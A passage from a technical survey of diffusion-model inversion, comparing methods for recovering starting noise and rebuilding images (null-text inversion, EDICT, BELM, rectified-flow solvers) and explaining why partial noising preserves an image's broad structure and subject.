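ReNoise failed this test badly on faces. Both ends of the arc produce almost exactly the same face, but the middle usually produces a corrupted picture, with an average error of 1.302. So even when the recovered noise reconstructs an image almost perfectly, other noise in the same region may not give a sensible image, which matters to anyone who plans to alter the recovered noise. The test is only indirect evidence about small alterations, though, because the halfway point can be far from both ends.

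Some methods try to solve the problem by penalising correlations in the estimated noise. This barely helped pix2pix-zero, whose noise error on faces was 0.796, practically the same as DDIM inversion's. ReNoise includes a similar penalty.

The hybrid method that Zeng and colleagues propose treats the first step differently. It searches for the slightly noisy image that one DDIM step would turn into the given picture:

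x̂_1 = the ξ that minimises ‖x_0 − f(ξ)‖

Here f is the DDIM step from the first noisy level to the clean image. The program starts with a guess and uses the gradient to update it 1,000 times. For every later step, it repeats the inversion formula, feeding each estimate of the noisier image back into the noise predictor. The search worked well at the first step but gave very inaccurate results at later ones. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect that noise in the later images makes the search harder.

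This hybrid had the lowest noise error on all three collections. On faces, its error was 0.239, compared with 0.879 for a method that used the repeated formula for every step, including the first. The first step therefore causes most of the error on faces, which agrees with what Staniszewski and colleagues found on other models. But 0.239 is still far from exact recovery, and the hybrid is slow. It took 76 seconds per image on a workstation graphics processor, compared with 32 for ReNoise and 1.5 for DDIM inversion.

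Research on watermarks also separates rebuilding an image accurately from recovering its original noise. Some watermarks are patterns hidden in the starting noise, so detecting them requires recovering that noise well enough to find the pattern. *FARI* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested EDICT and BELM, two methods designed to rebuild images very accurately, on one such watermark in Stable Diffusion 2.1. On undamaged images, DDIM inversion and EDICT detected every watermark, but BELM detected only 88 per cent. Averaged over various kinds of damage, such as compression and cropping, the detection rates were 96 per cent for DDIM inversion, 95 for EDICT and 54 for BELM. BELM may have done poorly partly because the images were made with strong guidance, and BELM is sensitive to a mismatch between generation and inversion.

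Yang and colleagues trained their own method directly on the second goal. They drew noise, generated an image from it, damaged the image, and trained a network to return the original noise in a single step. The method detected 99.7 per cent of the watermarks in damaged images, but they consider it unsuitable for editing because it is not precise enough on undamaged images.

Latent models make the starting noise even harder to recover. Anyone who has only the finished image must first run it through the encoder, which doesn't return exactly the latent that the model produced. In their study of strong guidance, Zeng and colleagues avoided this error by inverting the model's own final latent, which someone with only the image wouldn't have.

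For some generated images, an outsider can find the exact starting noise without inversion. Programs usually compute the noise from a number called a seed, and many allow only about 4.3 billion seeds. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, built a tool that can search through these seeds, provided the attacker knows which model made the image. It found the seeds of about 95 per cent of the images they tested from CivitAI, a site for sharing generated images, taking 140 minutes per seed.

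## Can an inverted image be made to come back exactly?

Wallace, Gokul and Naik (*EDICT*, 2022) tested how closely Stable Diffusion could rebuild 5,000 captioned photographs after plain DDIM inversion. They ran the test once without a prompt and once with the caption at full guidance strength. The table gives the mean squared error of the rebuilt photographs, for pixel values scaled from −1 to 1.

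| Steps | Autoencoder alone | DDIM, no prompt | DDIM, caption with full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.418 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.497 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.509 |

The autoencoder column shows the error from encoding and decoding a photograph with no inversion in between. Inverting the latent can't remove that error, so "exact" means that the latent comes back unchanged. Without a prompt, more steps bring the total error close to the autoencoder error, but with guidance they make it slightly worse. Wallace and colleagues traced the failure to the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, which guidance amplifies. At high noise levels, this difference changed erratically from one step to the next, although each prediction changed little.

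Researchers can now remove most or all of the error by adjusting the empty prompt during generation, repeating each inversion step, storing the noise for every step, or replacing DDIM with a procedure whose steps can be undone algebraically. Of these methods, only repeating the inversion steps is meant to produce a single grid of noise from which ordinary DDIM can rebuild the image. The others need extra stored numbers or a different generating procedure.

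### Adjusting the empty prompt

Editing usually needs strong guidance, but inversion works best with little or none. Null-text inversion (Mokady et al.) first inverts the photograph at guidance strength λ = 1 and saves the latent at every noise level. It then generates from the recovered noise at λ = 7.5, steering each step back towards the saved latent to correct the mismatch caused by the stronger guidance.

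The steering works through the embedding of the empty prompt, which is the set of numbers that the language network produces for a text with no words. Guidance combines two noise estimates:

λ · ε(x_t, t, c) − (λ − 1) · ε(x_t, t, ∅_t)

Here ∅_t is the empty-prompt embedding, which may now differ from step to step. At each step the program uses gradients to search for the ∅_t that minimises

‖x*_{t−1} − x_{t−1}‖²

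where x*_{t−1} is the saved latent and x_{t−1} is the latent that the guided DDIM step produces. The next search starts from x_{t−1}, because later generation will have to pass through that latent, including whatever error remains in it. At λ = 7.5 the empty-prompt estimate has a weight of −6.5, so small changes to it have a large effect.

In the one-number example, with the prompt that reduces the variance to 0.125, inverting the number 1 at λ = 1 gives 1.561, and denoising at λ = 2 returns only 0.291. That step returns exactly 1 if we change its empty-prompt estimate from 1.745 to 3.164. A real program can change the estimate only indirectly, through the embedding, so it gets close to the saved latent but doesn't always reach it. The saved latents start with the photograph's own latent, so the steering ends at the photograph even though the inversion was approximate.

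Mokady and colleagues adjusted only the empty prompts, for practical reasons. If the program changed the embedding of the user's prompt, that embedding would no longer correspond to words the user could edit. Changing the network's weights would require a separate copy of the model for each photograph. The adjusted empty prompts can be reused for many edits of the same picture, but each step needs its own, because a single shared embedding rebuilt pictures considerably less well.

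The search is slow. In their tests, 50 search iterations took 20 seconds and 1,000 took 3 minutes 45 seconds. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) avoids the search by using the photograph's own prompt in place of the empty one. When the model rebuilds the photograph, both estimates are then the same, and the guidance formula reduces to

λ · ε(x_t, t, c) − (λ − 1) · ε(x_t, t, c) = ε(x_t, t, c)

which is ordinary generation at λ = 1. For an edit, the new prompt replaces c in the first term only, so guidance amplifies the difference between the new description and the old one. The published version, *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025), reports visually equivalent reconstructions at more than 30 times the speed.

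This shortcut removes the error from mismatched guidance but not the error of DDIM inversion itself. In the example, it returns 0.582, the same as using λ = 1 in both directions. *Improving Tuning-Free Real Image Editing with Proximal Guidance* makes the general point that the substitution is the exact solution if the target is DDIM's own imperfect reconstruction, but only an approximation if the target is the original photograph.

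### Repeating the inversion step

The exact reverse of a DDIM step has the unknown x_t on both sides:

x_t = A · x_{t−1} + B · ε(x_t, t)

where A and B depend only on the two signal shares. A fixed-point method starts with a guess for x_t, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess and repeats. If the guesses settle down, the final one satisfies the equation, and one ordinary DDIM step turns it back into x_{t−1}.

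With a variance of 0.25 and no prompt, the equation in the one-number example is x_t = 0.894 + 0.5 · x_t. Starting from 1, the guesses are 1.394, 1.592, 1.690 and 1.740, and each repetition halves the distance to the exact answer of 1.789. Denoising the first guess, which is the result of plain DDIM inversion, gives 0.780, and denoising the fourth gives 0.972.

The factor that multiplies x_t on the right, here 0.5, determines how fast the guesses converge. For numbers with a variance of 0.01, which stood for a smooth area such as sky, the factor is 0.96, so halving the error takes 18 repeats and getting within 1 per cent takes more than a hundred. Guidance also raises the factor. With the prompt from the example, it is 0.67 at λ = 1 and 0.83 at λ = 2. At λ = 3 it reaches 1, and the generating step turns every number into 0, so no noisy number leads back to the original. Above λ = 3, an answer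 exists again, but each repeat moves the guess further from it. Real steps are much smaller, which keeps the factor lower, but inversion still does badly in practice on smooth areas and with strong guidance.

Two well-known methods modify the plain repetition. AIDI (accelerated iterative diffusion inversion) uses Anderson acceleration, a standard numerical technique that combines several past guesses to estimate where the sequence is heading. *ReNoise* (2024) takes a weighted average of the guesses and adjusts the noise estimates to make the result easier to edit. Every repeat takes another run of the network, so a 50-step inversion with three runs per step needs 150 runs instead of 50.

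Chen and colleagues, whose own estimator avoids repetition, compared these methods on 4,498 photographs with Stable Diffusion XL at λ = 1:

| Method | Network runs per step | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 1 | 0.314 |
| Plain repetition | 2 | 0.225 |
| Plain repetition | 3 | 0.208 |
| Plain repetition | 4 | 0.199 |
| Plain repetition | 5 | 0.201 |
| AIDI | 3 | 0.221 |
| ReNoise | 3 | 0.241 |
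| Chen and colleagues' estimator | 1 | 0.205 |

Most of the gain comes from the first repeat, and the fourth makes the result marginally worse. Individual photographs follow this pattern less closely, and a number of repeats that works for one can fail for another. At three runs per step, plain repetition did better than either refinement, AIDI or ReNoise. The comparison may be unfair to AIDI, because Chen and colleagues had to write their own version of it from the published description. ReNoise's adjustments can also fail badly, and for one photograph it returned a completely black image.

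The estimator of Chen and colleagues uses the clean photograph, which is available throughout the inversion. If the noise predictor's estimate of the clean image were always perfect, the program could compute x_t from x_{t−1} and the photograph without running the network. The estimate has some error, but the error changes little between steps, so the program reuses the error it calculated for the previous step. This gives a good first guess for x_t, and a single network run then completes the step.

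### Storing the noise for every step

DDPM, the random way of generating, seems an unlikely candidate for exact reconstruction because it adds fresh noise along the way. But if we choose that noise ourselves, we can make each step land wherever we like. A DDPM step is

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t) + σ_t · z_t

where μ(x_t) is the partly denoised image, σ_t is the amount of fresh noise and z_t is the random draw. Given any two images x_t and x_{t−1}, we can solve for the draw that leads from one to the other:

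z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ(x_t)) / σ_t

Huberman-Spiegelglas points out that exact recovery works with any sequence of images that ends with the photograph. The stored draws, or noise maps, correct for every error the network makes, so replaying them with the same prompt reproduces the photograph.

The choice of sequence matters when someone changes the prompt. The noise maps from an ordinary DDPM run are bad for editing. Even when the model generated the image and its true noise maps are known, a new prompt changes the layout of the picture. Huberman-Spiegelglas instead mixes the photograph with an independent sample of noise at each level. Because neighbouring images in the sequence then contain unrelated noise, each noise map has to make a large correction to get from one to the next. These maps do not have the statistics of ordinary sampling noise, but they carry a much stronger imprint of the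 photograph, which helps preserve its structure during an edit.

The method needs no search and only one network run per step. The steps don't depend on each other, so a program could compute them in any order. The drawback is storage. *LEDITS* (2023), which combines this inversion with a way of steering edits by text, counts T + 1 noise maps for T steps. Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 by 512 photograph has 16,384 numbers, so the maps for 100 steps contain about 1.6 million, roughly twice as many as the photograph. Having that much information makes the model's perfect reconstruction less surprising.

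### Steps that algebra can undo

A reversible sampler changes the generating procedure so that each step has an exact inverse. EDICT, the method of Wallace and colleagues, does this by carrying two copies of the image, x and u, which start from the same noise. We can write the ordinary DDIM step as x_{t−1} = a · x_t + b · ε(x_t, t), where a and b again depend only on the signal shares. EDICT updates each copy with a noise estimate for the other:

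x_{t−1} = a · x_t + b · ε(u_t, t)

u_{t−1} = a · u_t + b · ε(x_{t−1}, t)

To undo the step, start with the second line. Both u_{t−1} and x_{t−1} are available, so u_t is the only unknown, and it sits outside the network:

u_t = (u_{t−1} − b · ε(x_{t−1}, t)) / a

With u_t in hand, the first line gives

x_t = (x_{t−1} − b · ε(u_t, t)) / a

Both directions run the network on the same inputs, so nothing needs approximating.

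In the one-number example without a prompt, a = 1.118, b = −0.5 and the noise estimate is 1.118 times its input. Setting both copies to 1 and undoing the step gives u_t = 1.394 and then x_t = 1.592. Running the step forwards gives

x: 1.118 · 1.592 − 0.5 · 1.118 · 1.394 = 1

u: 1.118 · 1.394 − 0.5 · 1.118 · 1 = 1

Neither copy is close to 1.789, the value from which ordinary DDIM would return 1. They are the first two guesses of the fixed-point method, and on their own they would denoise to 0.890 and 0.780. EDICT recovers the image exactly only if both copies are kept.

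The two copies tend to drift apart when the steps are large, which distorts the generated images. Wallace and colleagues therefore mix them slightly after each step:

x′ = p · x + (1 − p) · u

u′ = p · u + (1 − p) · x′

This mixing multiplies the gap between the copies by p². Wallace and colleagues usually set p to 0.93, which shrinks the gap by about 14 per cent per generating step. Inversion has to undo the mixing, so it widens the gap by about 16 per cent per step. Over 50 steps, that is some 1,400-fold if nothing else affects the gap. Rounding errors grow with it, so the program uses 64-bit numbers instead of the model's usual 16-bit ones. A much smaller p would ruin the inversion, even though it is exact in algebra. Wallace and colleagues found values from 0.90 to 0.97 generally effective for 50 steps.

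With these settings, EDICT's reconstruction error matched the autoencoder's to six decimal places, with and without guidance. EDICT runs the network twice per step and follows the underlying differential equation less accurately than DDIM does. *Rex* (2025) cites a proof that EDICT is a zero-order method, meaning that the error of one step shrinks only in proportion to the step size. Halving the step size halves the error per step but doubles the number of steps, so the total error may not fall.

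*Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) set out to remove the doubled cost. Its method, BDIA, computes each image from the previous two and runs the network only on the middle one of the three. A later method, BELM, generalises both EDICT and BDIA. Its recommended version is especially simple if the noise levels are evenly spaced. On the rescaled images y_t = x_t / √ᾱ_t, with a spacing of h in the noise ratio, the step is

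y_{t−1} = y_{t+1} − 2h · ε(x_t, t)

Moving the last term to the other side gives y_{t+1}. The middle image x_t is available in both directions, so the reversal is exact and takes one network run per step.

Rules of this kind can amplify small disturbances, a weakness well known in numerical analysis. Suppose the noise estimate is proportional to y, and h is such that the rule becomes y_{t−1} = y_{t+1} − 0.2 · y_t. The intended solution multiplies the value by 0.905 at each step, but the rule also has a solution that multiplies it by −1.105. Any small disturbance contains some of this second solution, which flips sign at every step and grows about 120-fold over 48 steps. Replaying an inversion unchanged introduces almost no disturbance, but using a new prompt introduces a large one.

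Rex again carries two copies, but it can build its steps from any standard solver in the Runge–Kutta family, including solvers more accurate than Euler's. It updates the first copy with a forward step computed from the second, then updates the second by subtracting a backward step computed from the first. This takes twice as many network runs as the underlying solver, but disturbances die out for at least some step sizes. Rex inherits this property from a more general construction called McCallum–Foster.

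### What exactness costs in editing

Barancikova and colleagues compared the reversible samplers with explicit and effectively symmetric (EES) solvers. A backward EES step only approximately undoes a forward step, but the mismatch shrinks very quickly as the steps get smaller. EES solvers also suppress disturbances over a much wider range of step sizes than the reversible samplers do.

Every method had a budget of 48 network runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which allowed 48 steps for DDIM, BDIA and BELM, 24 for EDICT, and 16 and 12 for the two EES solvers. The first test used 700 images from PIE-Bench, which gives each image an old prompt, a new prompt and a hand-marked area to edit. LPIPS outside the marked area measured damage to the background. Inside that area, a CLIP score, computed by a network trained to pair pictures with captions, measured how well the result matched the new prompt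 (higher is better).

The second test required much larger changes. The researchers took 140 of the images and gave each one the next image's prompt, so the model might have to turn a picture into something unrelated. They measured this test's CLIP score over the whole image, so the two CLIP columns below aren't comparable.

| Method | Background LPIPS, small edits | CLIP, small edits | CLIP, large edits |
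|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum–Foster, Euler steps | 0.037 | 20.50 | 11.49 |
| EDICT | 0.045 | 21.26 | 21.88 |
| BDIA | 0.051 | 21.41 | 20.77 |
| Rex, Euler steps | 0.060 | 20.64 | 15.17 |
| Rex, midpoint steps | 0.068 | 21.62 | 22.77 |
| BELM | 0.075 | 21.28 | 22.19 |
| EES, 12 steps | 0.063 | 21.64 | 23.66 |

For small edits, the methods that kept the background best tended to follow the prompt least. DDIM, at the other extreme, matched the prompt well but badly altered the background. BELM and the midpoint version of Rex did worse than EES on both measures, so the trade-off isn't strict. Some of the differences are also small, and for each method the table shows only the better result from two versions of the model.

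The methods differed far more on large edits. The worst exact sampler scored 11.49 and often produced implausible pictures, while EES scored 23.66. But the best exact sampler, Rex with midpoint steps, scored within 0.9 of EES, so perfect reversibility doesn't by itself rule out large edits.

Barancikova and colleagues attribute the failures to numerical instability, but that explanation fits only part of the table. They say that disturbances die out at some step sizes in McCallum–Foster and Rex, but at none in BDIA and the evenly spaced version of BELM. Yet BDIA and BELM did far better on large edits than the Euler versions of McCallum–Foster and Rex. The steps in this test may have been too large for McCallum–Foster and Rex to benefit from their stability, but the experiment did not check this.

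EES has the opposite weakness. In a separate test on 100 photographs, its reconstruction error rose with guidance strength, while the exact samplers were largely unaffected. Fine-tuning the model to respond more smoothly to its input reduced that error substantially.

### Rectified-flow models

Newer image generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use rectified flow, which was meant to make paths between noise and images straight. Training draws a straight line from an image x_0 to random noise n,

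x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · n

and teaches a network v(x_t, t) to predict the velocity n − x_0, which is constant along the line. If the model followed such lines exactly, a single Euler step would lead from noise to image and another straight back.

The learned paths curve nonetheless. Many training lines pass through or near any given point, each on its way between a different image and a different noise, and the network can only learn their average velocity. The one-number example shows the result. If the images are numbers with variance 0.25, the best possible velocity estimate is

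v(x, t) = x · (t − 0.25 · (1 − t)) / (0.25 · (1 − t)² + t²)

A path that starts at 1 and follows this velocity first falls to 0.894, at t = 0.2, and then rises to 2. The path is curved even though every training line was straight.

Reverse Euler steps therefore drift for the same reason as DDIM inversion. With ten steps each way, the number 1 comes back as 0.742. *UniEdit-Flow* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that it helps to give the network the cleaner image together with the time of the step's noisier end, which is also one of the two conventions for DDIM. In the example, this raises the result to 0.907.

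Jiao and colleagues' own method, Uni-Inv, improves both the image and the time given to the network. It uses the velocity from the previous inversion step to guess where the current step will end, evaluates the network there, and then takes the step from the original position with the new velocity. In the example, the number comes back as 0.983. Uni-Inv needs one more network run than plain inversion, at the start. They prove that its error per step is proportional to the cube of the step size, compared with the square for a plain Euler step.

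Other methods correct for the curve directly. RF-Solver estimates how fast the velocity itself is changing and adds a corresponding term to each step:

x_{t+h} ≈ x_t + h · v + ½ · h² · (rate of change of v)

Estimating the rate of change takes extra network runs. According to *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion*, FireFlow gets similar accuracy per step from one run by reusing information from earlier steps. That paper also proposes a correction that pulls each velocity towards the average of the earlier ones without extra runs.

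Fixed-point methods can also be applied to rectified flow, but the equation for the inversion step seems to have several approximate solutions, some of which lead to much worse reconstructions. In *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness*, Kim, Yoon and Hong (2026) inverted the same image from 16 different initial guesses. After enough iterations, each guess nearly satisfied the equation, but the distances between the guesses were still about ten times as large as the remaining errors.

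Their method, SelFix, steers the repeated guesses towards a solution that keeps the path straight. Each repeat mixes the new guess with an anchor, the point the path would reach if it continued at its previous velocity. The anchor's weight falls towards zero, so the guesses still converge to a solution of the exact equation. Kim and colleagues prove this assuming that a repeat never moves two guesses further apart, which may not hold for a real network.

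SelFix also averages each new guess with earlier ones to damp oscillation. Suppose each repeat multiplies the error by −1.2, so the guesses alternate between sides of the solution and move further from it. Averaging each new guess equally with the previous one changes the factor to −0.1, and the guesses converge quickly.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on PIE-Bench with FLUX.1-dev, allowing each about 165 network runs. They measured reconstruction by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A PSNR of 20 decibels means a typical pixel error of a tenth of the full range, and each additional 6 decibels roughly halves the error. The last column gives the PSNR of the background after an edit.

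| Method | PSNR, reconstruction | LPIPS, reconstruction | PSNR, background after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 15.05 | 0.306 | 18.51 |
| Reverse Euler | 19.54 | 0.238 | 18.38 |
| RF-Solver | 21.31 | 0.200 | 19.65 |
| ReNoise | 22.97 | 0.116 | 18.64 |
| AIDI | 23.00 | 0.153 | 18.90 |
| FireFlow | 26.98 | 0.104 | 18.33 |
| SelFix | 28.29 | 0.074 | 19.79 |

SelFix gave the best reconstructions, but its 28.29 decibels still means a typical error of about 10 brightness levels out of 255, some of which comes from the autoencoder. Plain repetition, which worked well on Stable Diffusion XL, did worse here than no correction.

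It is unclear how much of SelFix's gain comes from choosing straighter paths. Without averaging, its PSNR fell to 16.77 dB, little better than plain repetition. With averaging and a random anchor, PSNR was 23.69 dB, so the straight-path anchor adds several decibels. Across methods, however, straightness predicts accuracy poorly. FireFlow's paths were slightly more curved than reverse Euler's, but its reconstructions were more than 7 dB better.

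*SlerpFlow* (Duan, Shu and colleagues, 2026) interprets the curvature in nearly the opposite way. Duan, Shu and colleagues argue that realistic images lie on a curved surface in the space of all possible images, so a path has to bend to stay near it, and straight Euler steps drift outwards. Their method takes each step along an arc. On PIE-Bench without prompts, they measured 11.10 decibels for reverse Euler, 16.97 for RF-Solver, 20.19 for FireFlow and 20.73 for their own method. The first three methods rank in the same order as in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, but their values are 4 to 8 decibels lower. Results depend so much on the set-up that the two groups' scores can't be compared directly.

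The methods also differ much less once someone edits the picture. SelFix beats reverse Euler by almost 9 decibels in reconstruction but by only 1.4 on backgrounds after editing, and FireFlow's lead disappears. A new prompt changes the velocities, however accurate the starting point is.

*DirectEdit* (2026) applies the idea of stored corrections to rectified flow. During an ordinary reverse Euler inversion, it records how far the latent moved at each step. To rebuild the photograph, it adds the recorded movement to the current latent, which gives the exact input the network received during inversion, and so the exact velocity to undo. This takes no extra network runs. Reconstruction alone does not require running the network again, because that input is already the next latent. Running it anyway helps with editing, because the program can run a perfect reconstruction alongside the edit and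 copy the network's internal features from the reconstruction to the edit at every step.

*On Exact Editing of Flow-Based Diffusion Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how FlowEdit edits a picture without inverting it. The edited picture starts as a copy of the photograph. At each step, the program mixes the photograph with fresh random noise, then makes a second noisy image by adding the difference between the edited picture and the photograph to the first. It computes a velocity for the first image with the old prompt and for the second with the new prompt, then moves the edited picture along the difference between the two velocities. If the prompts and guidance strengths are the same, that difference is zero and the photograph stays exactly as it was.

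In practice FlowEdit uses different guidance strengths for the two prompts, so the empty-prompt terms do not cancel. Li and colleagues show that the resulting errors build up over the steps and can distort the picture. *DirectEdit* adds that FlowEdit's random noise makes it hard to keep fine detail. FlowEdit also does not recover the noise behind the image, so it cannot help anyone who wants to alter that noise.

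## Why does adding only part of the noise keep what the image shows?

Partial diffusion adds noise to an image only up to a middle level, then has the model denoise it from there. Some of the image is left at that level, so the result resembles the original, though less closely as the inversion depth (how far the image is taken toward pure noise) increases. Either mixing the image with random noise or stopping inversion early produces this partly noised image.

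### Trading faithfulness for realism

Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, used random noising to turn rough paintings into realistic pictures. A user paints a few coloured strokes, such as a grey block under a blue band for a church and sky. The program then takes three steps:

1. It chooses a depth t_0 between 0 (clean) and 1 (pure noise).
2. It mixes the painting with random noise up to that depth.
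3. It denoises the mixture with a model trained on photographs, adding fresh random noise at each step, as DDPM does.

The noise hides the hard edges and flat colours of the strokes but leaves the rough layout visible. The model was trained only on photographs, so it replaces what the noise hid with photographic detail that fits the layout.

Meng and colleagues measured the effect of depth on pictures of churches. They made the paintings automatically, by smoothing photographs and reducing them to six colours, and ran SDEdit at eleven depths from 0.01 to 1. They measured faithfulness by the squared pixel difference between painting and result, and realism by KID (kernel inception distance), which, like FID, compares two sets of images through a network's responses. Greater depth made the results more realistic and less faithful.

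Depths from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable paintings. With the church model's noise schedule, the signal share falls from about 0.40 at depth 0.3 to about 0.03 at depth 0.6, so even a depth of 0.3 hides much of the painting. A blank white canvas needs a greater depth, because no realistic picture is close to it.

At a depth of 0.5, the church pictures had a squared difference of 37.7 and a KID of 0.016, compared with 68.5 and 0.035 for the best competing method. All the competitors were GANs (generative adversarial networks), an older type of image generator, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Using fifty colours in the painting instead of three lowered KID from 0.023 to 0.013 but hardly changed the squared difference.

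The trade-off is different for someone who starts from a photograph, which is already realistic at depth 0. Going deeper lets the model change the picture more, but makes the result less faithful to the photograph. Attackers who want a small, unnoticed change therefore have a reason to keep the depth low.

### Why broad structure outlasts detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. The spatial frequency f of a pattern is the number of waves that fit across the image. Low frequencies make up broad shapes such as a horizon or the outline of a head, and high frequencies make up hair, grass and grain.

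Photographs have most of their power, the squared strength of the waves that make up the image, at low frequencies, which form the broad patterns. The power of a natural image falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^α, where α is often near 2. Random noise has the same average power at every frequency, because each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours'. As the noise grows, it therefore hides the finest patterns first and the broadest last. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin, 2022) uses this to explain why diffusion models build images from coarse to fine.

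Suppose that an image has power 100/f² at frequency f and the noise has power 1. The mixing formula multiplies the image's power by ᾱ and the noise's power by 1 − ᾱ. The image stands above the noise where

ᾱ · 100/f² > 1 − ᾱ

which is the same as

f < 10 · √(ᾱ/(1−ᾱ))

At ᾱ = 0.9, the image's structure is stronger than the noise up to f = 30, which in an image 256 pixels wide means waves as short as about 9 pixels. The limit falls to f = 10 (about 26 pixels) at ᾱ = 0.5 and to f = 5 (about 51 pixels) at ᾱ = 0.2. At ᾱ = 0.08, halfway through the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the limit is about f = 3, so only waves that span at least a third of the image's width are still stronger than the noise.

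Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, uses the same rule but stresses that the cut-off is gradual. We can work out how gradual it is if the strength of each wave follows a bell curve, like the values in the one-number example, and the model denoises perfectly with fresh random noise. Let r be the ratio of image power to noise power at a given frequency. The correlation between a wave's strength in the original and in the new picture is then r/(1 + r):

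| Frequency | ᾱ = 0.9 | ᾱ = 0.5 | ᾱ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| f = 5 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| f = 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| f = 30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

At ᾱ = 0.5, the model keeps the broadest of these waves almost unchanged and redraws the finest almost from scratch. A wave exactly as strong as the noise has a correlation of 0.5, so the model keeps some of it.

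The rule describes averages over many images, and single photographs depart from it. Dieleman measured an exponent of 2.45 on one set of photographs and suggests that the smooth surfaces of man-made objects explain the difference from 2. Sound recordings don't follow the pattern, because their average power peaks at a middle frequency. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) measured the coarse and fine parts of generated images separately during noising and found that the coarse part was not completely corrupted until the end.

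The coarse-to-fine order also depends on the kind of noise. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) found that models whose noise corrupts all frequencies at the same rate performed about as well as ordinary ones on standard image benchmarks. A diffusion model can therefore generate good images without working from coarse to fine. Partial diffusion with such a model presumably wouldn't protect broad structure in the same way.

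### When the subject changes

The same broad shapes can belong to different subjects, such as a dog and a wolf. The church experiment can't show how much noise can be added before the subject is lost, because a model trained only on churches generates a church whatever it starts from.

The "semantic content" of a picture is what it shows, as distinct from its exact pixels, and researchers usually measure it with a trained network. Meng and colleagues, for example, made simplified paintings from 6,000 portraits, turned them into realistic faces with SDEdit, and ran a commercial face-analysis program on the results. The program's accuracy was 81 per cent for gender, 92 per cent for glasses and 75 to 89 per cent for three hair colours. The figure for glasses is hard to interpret, because a program that always answered "no glasses" would also score well if few people wore them.

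Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, measured how an image's subject changes with the depth of noising. They used a model trained on ImageNet and gave it no class label, so its output depended only on the noisy image and the random draws. They noised 10,000 photographs, ten from each of 1,000 classes, to various depths and denoised them with fresh random noise.

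They then fed each original and its new version to ConvNeXt, an image classifier. The early layers of a classifier respond to local features, and its last layer gives a score for each class. At every layer, the researchers compared the responses to the two images by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the response patterns are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The early layers' responses changed first, and smoothly, as more noise was added. The class scores stayed similar for longer, then diverged sharply about halfway to pure noise. Beyond that point, the early layers' responses were the most similar to the original's, so features of the original survived in a picture of something else. For example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the headlights. Three ResNets, classifiers with a different design, showed the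 same overall pattern.

This contradicts a remark by Ho and colleagues that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. The apparent conflict with the frequency argument comes from a different meaning of "low-level". Sclocchi and colleagues call an eye or an ear a low-level feature because it is part of something larger, and such a part can be big enough to remain visible under a good deal of noise.

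To explain the abrupt change, they analysed artificial data built like a tree. A class consists of two parts, each part of two smaller parts, and so on for ten levels. In one version, each level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol can appear as any of 8 pairs at the level below. Only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs are therefore valid, so a clear symbol helps to identify an uncertain neighbour.

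Let p be the average confidence in the correct symbol at one level. In this version, their formula for the confidence at the next level up is approximately

p′ = (p² + 0.0069 · (1−p²)) / (p² + 0.25 · (1−p²))

The class is recoverable if the noise leaves a confidence above a threshold of about 0.29 at the lowest level. A confidence of 0.35 there grows at every level and reaches 0.97 for the class, while 0.20 shrinks to 0.03, which is no better than guessing among 32 classes. Near the threshold, a small increase in noise can make the class unrecoverable. Some of the smallest parts survive by chance on either side of the threshold.

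An abrupt change alone is not evidence of this structure. In a control experiment on data with two simple clusters and no parts, the class scores also dropped at a certain depth. But the scores for all the layers dropped with them, whereas for photographs the early layers' scores dropped less.

A second study, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024), examined which regions of a picture change together. The researchers noised and denoised 344 photographs 128 times each at each noise level, divided each picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and used CLIP to describe each patch. Neighbouring patches tended to change in blocks, which were largest at 0.6 to 0.7 of the way to pure noise. The class scores dropped at about 0.6.

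They also proved that the fall in power with frequency can't produce this peak by itself. In artificial images with that property but no hierarchy of parts, the regions that change together keep growing until only noise is left. The frequency argument therefore explains why detail goes first, but not why the subject is lost abruptly.

It is unclear why the class changed halfway in the first study and somewhat later in the second. This may be partly because the first study reported the most common similarity at each depth, while the second reported the average. The same depth can also leave a different share of the signal under a different noise schedule, so neither figure is a general limit for partial diffusion. A text prompt or class label might keep the subject the same at greater depths. Sclocchi and colleagues used a model without labels so that the class would change at an intermediate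 depth.

These measurements are less reliable on attacked images, because an attack is meant to change the class scores without changing the subject.

### Random noise and partial inversion at the same depth

*OSMGen* (2025), a method for generating satellite images from map data, uses partial inversion to control the strength of an edit. It inverts an existing image to a chosen depth and generates the edited image from there. A smaller depth keeps more of the original. *DIA* (2025) presents inversion as a way to avoid the randomness of SDEdit.

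A randomly noised image and an inverted one have about the same amount of noise at the same depth, but only the noise from inversion encodes the photograph's detail.

The one-number example shows the difference. The numbers have a variance of 0.25, and we take the number 1 to a signal share of 0.8. With very small steps, inversion turns it into 1.265, and deterministic denoising turns that back into 1. Random noising instead gives 0.894 plus 0.447 times a random draw, so the result varies from run to run:

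| Way to the middle level | Way back | Average result | Standard deviation |
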